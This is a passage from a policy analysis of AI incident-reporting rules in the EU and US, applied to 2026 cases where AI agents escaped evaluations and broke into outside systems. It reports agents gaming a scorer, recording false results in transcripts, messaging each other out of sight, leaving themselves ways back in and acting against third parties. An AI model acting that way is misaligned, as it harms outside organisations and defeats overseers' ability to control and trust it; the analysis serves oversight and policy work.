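Under Commitment 9, a developer only has to describe the evidence it holds. It could tell the AI Office that it has 1,200 transcripts without handing any over, unless the AI Office asked for more. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish the records of what engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

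The developer can submit later a root-cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed, and any related pattern it has noticed, such as data on near misses. Separating the chain of events from the root cause makes sense, because OpenAI knew within days that its agents had entered Hugging Face but was still partly wrong about why.

### Updates, the final report and an invented case

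While an incident remains unresolved, the developer must file an intermediate report at least every four weeks. Each one must update the information in the first report and add anything that was missing. This avoids the gap in NHTSA's current order for facts that a company knew but left out.

The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution and must cover all nine items. An incident is resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The developer makes the initial judgement, so it can delay its root-cause analysis by keeping the incident open, as long as it keeps filing updates. It also writes the analysis itself, and GovAI has criticised the lack of a requirement for an independent investigation.

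Sixty days is a reasonable time for the analysis, judging by Anthropic's experience. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its models' behaviour 41 days after publishing it. But the UK AI Security Institute's supporting evidence arrived only in late October, and Commitment 9 includes no stage for correcting a final report.

The table applies the stages to the invented case of Norland, whose agent broke into a parcel company's server on 2 March and copied a customer file. Norland's staff learned that their model was responsible when they read the transcript on 24 March. The table assumes that Norland files each report on its last permitted day and resolves the incident on 15 May, after sealing its sandbox, checking its other evaluations and confirming that the parcel company is secure.

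| Stage | Rule | What Norland reports | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | Five days after awareness of the model's involvement | One run, one server and the copied file; Norland does not know whether other runs got out | 29 March |
| Intermediate report | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved | Two more runs got out the same way, the earliest on 11 February | 26 April |
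| Final report | 60 days after resolution | All nine items, including the root cause | 14 July |

In the original story Norland notified the authority on 30 March, which would have been a day late.

The table also shows that updates can delay important facts. By 9 April, Norland knew about the other two runs, which made the incident older and larger than it had reported, but it could wait until 26 April to say so. The SEC would want a missing fact within four business days. Legislators could combine the two approaches by requiring an update every four weeks and setting a much shorter deadline for any fact that changes who is at risk.

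Norland must keep its documentation for at least five years from the date of each document or of the incident, whichever is later. The chapter also tells developers to set up their record keeping in advance, because information about an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company notices the incident.

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the form has no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final.

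### Article 73 and high-risk systems

A separate duty applies to high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring, the administration of justice or the safety parts of machinery. Under Article 73, the provider reports to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred, not to the AI Office. If a diagnostic product built on a large general-purpose model injured a patient, the product's maker might have to report under Article 73 and the model's developer under Article 55.

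The provider must report immediately after it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. According to Better Regulation's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, the report is due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that a provider can meet these deadlines with an incomplete first report. The schedule has no five-day deadline for cyberattacks and does not require updates every four weeks.

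Article 73 requires the provider to investigate but, unlike Commitment 9, forbids it from altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has informed the authorities. Examples in the Commission's draft guidance include replacing a component directly involved in the incident or overwriting a dataset, according to the law firm Freshfields. A similar rule would help with frontier models too, as long as it did not stop a company from cutting off an agent that was still attacking someone.

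The Commission issued the guidance for consultation in September 2025, with its own reporting form. The draft does not cover Article 55 (European Commission, 2025). To avoid duplicate reports, it proposes that companies in sectors that already have equivalent duties, such as those under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, would use Article 73 only for violations of fundamental rights. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft after the EU changed the Act's timetable this summer.

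That change makes it hard to tell when Article 73 applies. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for safety parts of regulated products. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

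The reporting duty is formally in force, but it probably applies to almost no one in practice, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. Until those rules apply, a provider could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. For now, the relevant duty for incidents at frontier developers is the one in Article 55.

### What makes an incident serious

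Both duties use the definition in Article 3(49) of the Act. A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results. A guide by Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, lists them:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
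- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is much wider than California's. One seriously injured person is enough, indirect causes count, and the damage does not have to reach a billion dollars, but there must still be harm. When responders found on 27 June that agents were moving around OpenAI's own network, this was probably what the Code calls a near miss, which a developer mentions only as part of a pattern connected with a separate, serious incident.

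The Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches, although the Code sets a separate deadline for reporting them. The Code's glossary gives the Act priority where the two differ, so on a strict reading a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of the four results in the definition. Theft of personal data would often qualify, because EU privacy law protects a fundamental right. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 case, in which the model downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories, therefore looks reportable if EU law protected those users.

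The Hugging Face breach is less clear. The agents read no customer records except operational metadata, so the argument would depend largely on whether stolen credentials and private code amount to serious harm to property. Yet the breach was plainly a cyberattack, and it is hard to believe that the drafters meant the five-day deadline to exclude it. A sensible developer would report such a case and let the AI Office decide.

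Posts on a dormant wiki fit the definition worst of all. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so no deadline obviously applies. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI had handled Hugging Face as a security incident but the wiki as a case of misalignment. A company's internal label for an event can easily determine whether anyone consults its lawyers, though it should not determine whether the company tells an authority.

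### Whether research is exempt

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published by the think tank cep, Anselm Küsters concludes that the breach therefore likely falls outside the Act's reporting rules. A related argument is that Article 55 applies only to models on the market, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype never intended for release.

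The best argument against exempting all development is the Act's own wording. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a duty to report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Those words would have little effect if all development were exempt.

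A defender of the exemption can argue that the Act refers only to the development companies continue to do after they release a model. The Code contradicts that reading, because it refers to development both before and after a model reaches the market and applies Commitment 9 to the model's entire life. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act. A recital can help a court interpret a law, but it also cannot create a duty by itself.

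Article 2(8) also has its own exception, for testing in real-world conditions. Agents that break into a working company are operating in such conditions, but the exception seems to have been written for planned trials, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic planned to test its models on third parties.

The exemption is a weaker defence for models already on sale. A small share of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. If Sol was already on the EU market when the attack happened, OpenAI could not easily describe Sol's role as pre-release testing. The other agents ran the prototype, for which the exemption is a serious defence.

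Accepting that defence would limit the rule to released models and so exclude some of the most dangerous tests. A developer's most capable models are often unreleased, and it tests them with safeguards switched off. However, legislators had a good reason to keep a product law out of the laboratory, and a researcher whose experiment stays there should not have to report it. The sensible boundary would be the point at which a test affects somebody outside the laboratory, but the Act does not clearly draw it there.

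As signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic have already committed to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life. The dispute matters to them mainly because it leaves unclear whether the Commission could fine them for failing to report an incident that happened in testing.

### What the Commission has done since July

On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official added that the companies would report more information and that the Commission would consider following up more formally.

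If that account is right, OpenAI must have told the Commission within about a day, well inside the Code's five-day limit, because it found the link with Hugging Face on 20 July and published the next day. Anthropic had identified its three incidents by 24 July and published on 30 July. Five days would have ended on 29 July, so its notice could have been on time or a day late. The official gave no dates and did not say whether either company had used the Commission's form or only telephoned.

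These notices arrived when the Commission could do little with them. The reporting duty had applied since August 2025, but the AI Office gained its formal powers only on 2 August 2026. The Office can now demand information and access to models, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for supplying incomplete information. Another regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how officials open proceedings, appoint independent experts and hear a company's reply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

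Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the AI Office was also adding 38 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit alone. Staff numbers matter more under a staged schedule than under California's law because each open incident adds another report to read every month.

On 7 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report about the German wiki. He said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. But he would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay or only after the researchers had exposed the episode. The agents used the wiki in the spring, and Reuters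 had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about it weeks before the company spoke publicly.

The report is still useful evidence of how the duty works. OpenAI filed it for an event that arguably met no definition, while no report under California's law is publicly known. A cautious company may report more under a vague duty backed by large fines than under a precise duty with a high threshold.

By early September the Commission had also begun using its new powers by sending requests for information to selected developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) noted that the Commission did not name them. On 9 October it convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the panel that the requests covered security,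 outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Nearly three months after the companies first got in touch, their early notice had still not given officials all the facts they wanted.

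On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected EU-based organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies.

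The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This claim would not depend on whether either company reported late, and a late-reporting case against OpenAI over Hugging Face would be weak. But the research exemption would still apply, because it would exempt internal testing from the duty to assess risks as well as the duty to report.

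The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot punish them for the Hugging Face breach or the Anthropic break-ins, because these all took place before 2 August, when the power to fine began to apply. That argument does not cover their replies to the autumn's requests. If either company left out something important, the Commission might find it easier to fine the company for an incomplete answer than for the incident itself.

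## The US federal government's voluntary reporting

The US federal government wants AI developers to report incidents, but no federal law specifically requires them to. In October 2026, three agencies published guidance that defines an incident far more broadly than California or New York does. The guidance is voluntary, so developers face no penalty for ignoring it.

### The Accord and the task force

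The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor might find an incident that a company had missed or not disclosed, but agreeing to hire an auditor does not commit the company to report the incident to the government.

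The demand for incident reports came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its account of the false visa applications, the task force told developers to report any incident with their models immediately and to repair any harm quickly, as Hoefer recounts. The visa applications prompted this first "action", according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force added that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

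A company would have trouble working out what "immediately" means. Hoefer points out that the time could be counted from at least three dates in the case of the false police tip, since Claude sent it, Anthropic detected it and the police heard about it in three different months. "Immediately" can reasonably apply only from detection. It is also unclear what the task force could do to a company that didn't report an incident. The warning came after Anthropic had itself come forward and told the government about the visa applications.

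At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter and began a 120-day period of work, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). If the period runs from that meeting, it ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risk, including model control and accountability. It assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process through which developers would report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

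No finished process was publicly known by early December, and Fischer and Presta concluded on 30 November that companies still largely make these decisions themselves. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an undated item from the software vendor Emergent, says the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If that is right, officials have started working on incentives to report before publicly settling what a report should contain or when it is due.

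### What counts as a control incident

The day after the task force met, NIST, NSA and CISA, the federal standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, published ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. They wrote them mainly for organisations whose agents work on long tasks with little human supervision. An event is a "super intelligence control incident" if it meets three conditions:

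- one or more agents took significant actions
- neither the operator nor an adversary directed those actions
- the actions compromised policies, controls or security measures that the operator had imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight

The policies can be implicit, which is necessary because no developer can list everything an agent must not do. But people can then disagree about what the instructions implied. The agencies also advise developers to state the task's scope and limits clearly in the agent's instructions, which would prevent many of these disagreements.

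Under the definition, an incident "may or may not affect an external party". This part is the most useful to a developer in the first few days after an incident, because a transcript can often show that an agent left its assigned task long before the company learns whether it hurt anyone.

In a press release four days later, NSA (2026) described control incidents more narrowly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that relied on this description might not report an escape that stayed inside its own network. The guidance is the better authority because it contains the formal definition and all three agencies wrote it.

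A control incident can also occur without hacking. The established federal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, along with violations of law or security policy. NIST, NSA and CISA give examples of control incidents that could fall outside the cyber domain, such as an agent that moves physical machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authority. When an agent breaks into another company's server, the event is a control incident for the developer and a cybersecurity incident for the victim.

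In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. The agencies count the resulting actions as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. They apply the same rule to a model with an intentional backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that somebody planted.

The distinction is useful for learning, because a developer would fix an agent that follows strangers' orders differently from one that breaks rules unprompted. It is less useful on the first day, when the developer may not know which kind of failure occurred. An agent that logs in to a stranger's server may have read a malicious page hundreds of steps earlier, and somebody has to search the transcript to find out. If the developer waited for the answer before reporting, it would lose time in the cases where an attacker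 might still be active. Hoefer explains that the task force's demand covers breaches, hacks and jailbreaks as well as models that act on their own, so it avoids this problem.

A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". Read literally, this definition could include every test run in which the sandbox had an accidental route to the internet, even if the agent never used it. A developer with thousands of such runs would do better to report the faulty set-up once and give the number of runs.

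The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work and, for now, ask each organisation to set its own criteria. Two companies could therefore score the same escape differently, or disagree about whether it was "significant" enough to count.

### Applying the definition to known cases

In the visa case, the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. According to Hoefer, the department processed none of the 20 applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Hoefer thinks the case looks much like a control incident.

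That is probably right. Nobody told the model to use the live site, and its task was limited to the practice form. The only real doubt is whether its actions were significant, and repeatedly sending false applications to a government probably counts as significant. The federal definition covers incidents that cause no harm, whereas California's law would almost certainly not require a report because nobody was hurt. On a broad reading, the applications might also count as a cybersecurity incident, since the established definition includes violations of acceptable use policies.

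| Case | Who directed the action? | Which limit did the agent break? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents move around its network, June 2026 | Nobody | Limits on network access and on contact between agents | Yes, even before any outsider was affected |
| Visa applications, May and August 2026 | Nobody | Practice form only | Probably |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Partly Anthropic, which had the model invent tasks for web pages and carry them out | At most an implied rule against false statements | Arguable |
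| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | The attackers | Anthropic's rules for customers | No, because the attackers gave the instructions |

The police tip is harder to classify than the visa applications, although it caused more public anger. Filling in a form on the page was close to what Anthropic had asked for, so the classification depends on an implicit rule that the model should not send invented information to the police. Most people would accept that rule, but a company could say in good faith that its agent had followed a badly written instruction.

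The espionage campaign did far more damage than the visa applications, but it falls outside the definition of a control incident. A reporting process limited to control incidents would not cover it, which is a good reason for Michael's process to include misuse too.

### Evidence and the decision to restart

The practices call for much more than reporting to the federal government. Hoefer writes that after an incident a developer should also preserve the evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen its controls before the system resumes work.

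Tamper-resistant logs solve only part of the problem that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's transcripts, some of which recorded false results that an agent had produced. Investigators also need a record that the agent does not write. The agencies recommend limiting agents to an approved list of network addresses where possible, and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. The gateway's records would show which outside machines the agent contacted and when, whatever the agent wrote in its transcript. Investigators could compare these records with the transcript, and ask the owners of the outside machines for their records too.

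Another of the practices could make evidence harder to preserve. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend infrastructure that developers use once and then discard, along with limits on communication between agents. These measures would have made it much harder for OpenAI's agents to keep a message board on a shared server for weeks. But discarding a machine destroys the data on it, so the developer needs to copy the storage first, as OpenAI did before it rebuilt its server in July.

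A person also has to read the evidence. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance warns developers not to rely solely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this because there was so much data. People cannot read millions of transcripts, but they can test whether the monitors work and read the few transcripts on which a report to an authority depends.

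The after-action report may be more valuable than the root-cause analysis. It normally covers how staff responded as well as what went wrong. OpenAI's would have to explain why responders let the run continue on 27 June, which the outside investigation's terms excluded. The root cause can take longer to establish and is easier to get wrong, as both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered.

Before agents resume work, the developer should verify that its containment holds and strengthen it. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to learn of the relevant risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. They also want developers to look for places where agents could leave themselves a way back in or exchange messages unseen. In July, rebuilding the server was not enough to contain OpenAI's agents, because they had other flaws to use. A search for those flaws might have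 delayed the restart by days or weeks, so the decision should belong to someone senior enough to accept that delay.

### Whom to tell

The last three practices concern affected parties, the government and the public. Developers can share information about both incidents and near misses with all three agencies, so a company can contact them without first proving harm, or even a completed escape.

NIST, NSA and CISA also ask developers to create channels through which outsiders can report incidents, and to practise their response in drills. The break-ins of 2026 show why the channels matter. In the Hugging Face breach, each company held evidence that the other needed. The owner of a small website who finds an AI agent in the server logs is unlikely to know anyone at the company responsible, and may block the traffic without reporting it if there is no obvious address to write to.

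Parts of this system are unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants, held in May, before the summer's break-ins became public. The areas it lists for further work include collecting evidence, sharing incident information, and clarifying the responsibilities of the companies that develop, deploy and use a model. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents.

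### Candour, speed and the case for a duty

The voluntary approach has been quick. The agencies published their practices less than three months after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, and can revise them without a vote in Congress. CISA's mandatory reporting rule for critical infrastructure was still not final more than two years after the agency proposed it. A voluntary scheme can also use a broad definition. If every uninstructed action carried a possible fine, companies would fight for narrow wording, as they did in California.

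A company's lawyers have much the same reason to remove the worst facts from a voluntary report as from a mandatory one, because a prosecutor or plaintiff can use either unless the law protects it. Making reports voluntary therefore does less for candour than supporters expect. Companies are more candid when they are protected from the consequences, and a government can attach that protection to a mandatory report just as easily. The limit on regulatory liability that Emergent describes would help, but federal agencies cannot by themselves stop a private lawsuit or an action by a state attorney general. A company that leaves out a fact it knows, as Cruise did, should not benefit from that limit.

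The best argument for requiring companies to report incidents is that nobody can tell how many the voluntary approach misses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all said that their models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations or websites. According to Johnson, many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Officials have no way to check that guess if companies can choose what to tell them. The companies that search hardest for incidents and disclose the most also look the worst, which gives their competitors a reason not to search or disclose.

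According to GovAI, voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. The evidence therefore favours a duty to report when an agent has entered or acted on someone else's systems, because that outside party has an interest that the developer should not be able to waive. Near misses are better suited to voluntary reporting, because they are numerous and usually only the developer would know about them.

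Congress had imposed no such duty by early December. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote a letter urging the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). A bill would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks, partly addressing the criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few small research groups. This body could ask questions that investigators invited by a company agree not to ask. But it would first have to learn that a hack had happened, and if no victim noticed, it would depend on the developer to report it.

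Anthropic's shares began trading in November, according to the Associated Press, and as a public company it must now disclose material cybersecurity incidents under the SEC's rule. That rule covers a company's own systems and the information on them, so a break-in by Claude at another company would not necessarily qualify, even if investors would want to know about it.

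## What can be known by each deadline, and how the rules could change

After finding the first evidence in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each took about a day to establish that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and five to seven weeks to work out why. Most reporting deadlines fall between those two points, so companies that must explain an incident in their first report will usually have to guess.

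### What the companies knew, and when

The table counts from 20 July for OpenAI, when it linked its agents to Hugging Face, and from 23 July for Anthropic, when staff found the first suspicious transcripts. It is based on what each company had published or told others by about each date, so either company may have known some facts sooner. It leaves out the 2025 espionage campaign because Anthropic has not published dates for its warnings.

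| Fact | Developer | 1 day | 3 days | 15 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something happened | Both | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Models | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release" model | No change | The second model was an internal prototype | The prototype did most of it |
| Models | Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Also an early version of Opus 4.6 |
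| Outside parties | OpenAI | Hugging Face | No change | Also four accounts on four services | Details of two of the four |
| Outside parties | Anthropic | Three break-ins | Three organisations, one not yet reached | Also 14 other systems that installed a malicious package | A fourth organisation |
| Data | OpenAI | Test solutions | No change | Five datasets and search metadata, according to Hugging Face | Credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories |
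| Data | Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | Credentials and access to several hundred rows | Also downloaded emails and chats, and a deleted account |
| Cause | OpenAI | A software flaw, and agents seeking test answers | No change | No change | Agents trying to satisfy a scorer they had misunderstood |
| Cause | Anthropic | Unintended internet access | No change | An operational failure | Also biased reasoning and recklessness |
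| More cases | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | A few accounts in other evaluations | Activity in May, the German wiki and six more incidents |
| More cases | Anthropic | Search under way | Search under way | None in 141,006 runs beyond the three | One more, from January |

The facts known early were those an emergency responder needs: that a break-in had happened, who the main victims were and roughly how the agents had got out. Anthropic also knew by 30 July that Claude had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, and a victim can act on that information at once.

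The companies identified other victims and cases late because they had to search for them. A statement that the danger is over can also be premature. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models mainly responsible for the breach, but on 29 July OpenAI shut down another version from the same family that the staff had missed.

Both companies revised their explanations of the cause. OpenAI published its fuller explanation 37 days after making the link, and Anthropic withdrew its first explanation 48 days after its search began. At Cruise, the consultants' report on why the car had moved came 71 days after the crash. These cases suggest that two weeks is too short for reporting a root cause and that two months is about right, but three cases are too few to set a deadline by.

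Some causes of an incident are much easier to find than others. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as the task and the tools, and cognitive errors, meaning flaws in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. OpenAI knew about the flaw in its package server, a contextual factor, by the time it first posted. It did not report until late August that training had reinforced elaborate cheating and that the agents had misunderstood the scorer.

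Some context for the agents' behaviour also came out late. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. The company could probably have identified those tasks sooner, since it needed only its past test results. Still, it is generally fair to ask a company within days how an agent got out, but unrealistic to expect it to know why by then.

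### The start of the clock and its length

The next table applies three common time limits to the Hugging Face breach, with three possible starting dates.

| The clock starts on | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, when responders found agents moving around OpenAI's network | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July, when responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
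| 20 July, when OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. If the clock starts on 20 July, every deadline comes too late to prevent anything. If the clock starts on 5 July, the 72-hour and five-day deadlines fall before the breach, and the 15-day deadline falls a week after it ended.

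This calculation tests only timing, because the facts of 5 July may not have triggered any legal duty to report. Even the completed breach arguably triggered none under state law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition as the California and New York laws.

A report on 8 July might not have prevented the breach either. It would have described a compromised server that OpenAI had already rebuilt and a flaw it had already reported to the manufacturer. At best, an official would have asked how OpenAI knew that the agents had no other way out, when in fact they had found one just after midnight that day.

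In this case, the date the reporting period started mattered more than its length. Moving the start from 5 to 20 July delays every deadline by 15 days, while extending the limit from 72 hours to 15 days adds only 12. Starting on 27 June instead of 20 July makes every deadline 23 days earlier. Nobody noticed Anthropic's January break-in for seven months, so the choice between a three-day and a 15-day limit hardly matters there.

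A short limit is still necessary, because starting the clock early achieves little if the company can then wait two weeks. But much of the argument in California and New York has been about the number of hours or days, while both laws leave open whose knowledge starts the clock. Legislators could settle that by starting it when anyone whose job is to respond to safety or security alerts has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. They would also need to require companies to investigate alerts promptly.

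The trigger for reporting needs to change too. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer often cannot tell whether an event involved deception or showed increased risk without the information that a report is supposed to produce. They would base reporting on whether information is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, or reveals failures of safety and security. A security failure would be the most practical trigger, because developers can use logs to show that an agent crossed a boundary, while lawyers could dispute at length whether the crossing was unexpected.

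### What belongs in the first report

The experience of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that a developer can fairly provide these facts within about three days:

- when it noticed the incident, and when it thinks the incident began
- which models were involved, including unreleased ones
- which outside parties it knows or suspects were affected, and whether it has told them
- how the agent got out, as far as anyone knows
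- the most serious harm that staff handling the incident know about
- whether the activity is continuing, and what the company has stopped

OpenAI could have given most of this on 21 July, and Anthropic by 27 July. The item on harm is meant to prevent omissions like Cruise's.

A developer should be able to write "unknown" for any item. Sidhu and colleagues' reporting template allows this for numbers as well as dates. The reporter must describe suspected contributing factors but can select "unknown" from the list, and the number of people affected is optional. The authority gives the first report an identification number, and later reports use the same number so that officials can follow the changes.

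The template fits a product on the market better than a laboratory test. Its list of intended uses runs from facial recognition to conversational AI but has no entry for evaluation, so OpenAI would have had to choose "other". It also defines the end of an incident as the date when the system returned to normal functioning. OpenAI's rebuilt server was working normally on 6 July, but two days later agents were using it to reach the internet. It would be better to ask companies when they last saw unauthorised activity and how they checked that it had stopped.

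Where quick reporting would interfere with containing an incident, Arnold and Llerena would accept an even shorter first step: a simple notice, followed by a fuller report after the incident or when officials request one. They also think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have later deadlines. Later deadlines are reasonable for explaining the cause but riskier for the notice itself, because on the first day a developer may wrongly believe that an incident is over.

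Supplementary reports should give the full list of victims, the data taken, the number of runs, the root cause, the results of any search for similar cases and an account of how staff responded. Companies should report earlier warnings sooner than the root cause, perhaps within 15 days, because they can search their own alerts and tickets much faster than they can reconstruct what a thousand agents did. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the alert of 27 June by 4 August, about three weeks before publishing it.

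A final report at around 60 days should still be open to correction, and urgent facts should not wait for it.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends seven changes to state and EU rules. One would make reports of near misses mandatory. Good evidence from other industries supports this proposal, but it could require companies to file a very large number of reports. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If the same ratio held for AI, Anthropic's four break-ins would correspond to as many as 1,200 near misses.

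A full report on every event would overwhelm a small office. A developer could instead report individually whenever an agent defeats a security boundary, as OpenAI's agent did in June, and report lesser events through voluntary channels or in a periodic summary. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and California already receives quarterly risk summaries that could include counts of lesser events. Wei and Heim found agreement among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

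GovAI's best-supported recommendation is to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's four victims all happened during tests. Earlier proposals often left such incidents out. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) treats frontier AI development as critical to national security, yet its mandatory regime applies after deployment. Sidhu and colleagues likewise limit their monitoring guidelines to deployed systems. A rule could avoid burdening ordinary research by exempting experiments that stay inside the laboratory.

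The brief would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI's case strongly supports this, because the terms it agreed with METR and Redwood excluded OpenAI's own response to the warnings. One model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents but does not regulate airlines. Wei and Heim say companies cooperate more because the board is independent of politics and is willing to let outside experts take part.

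An investigator of AI incidents would need unusual access. Ezell and colleagues note that replaying an incident can require the same version of the model and the same software around it. OpenAI has sensibly moved the prototype's files to restricted storage, but an outside investigator would need a legal right to use them there. GovAI's word "sufficiently" also needs a definition, and a break-in at another organisation's production systems would be a sensible minimum.

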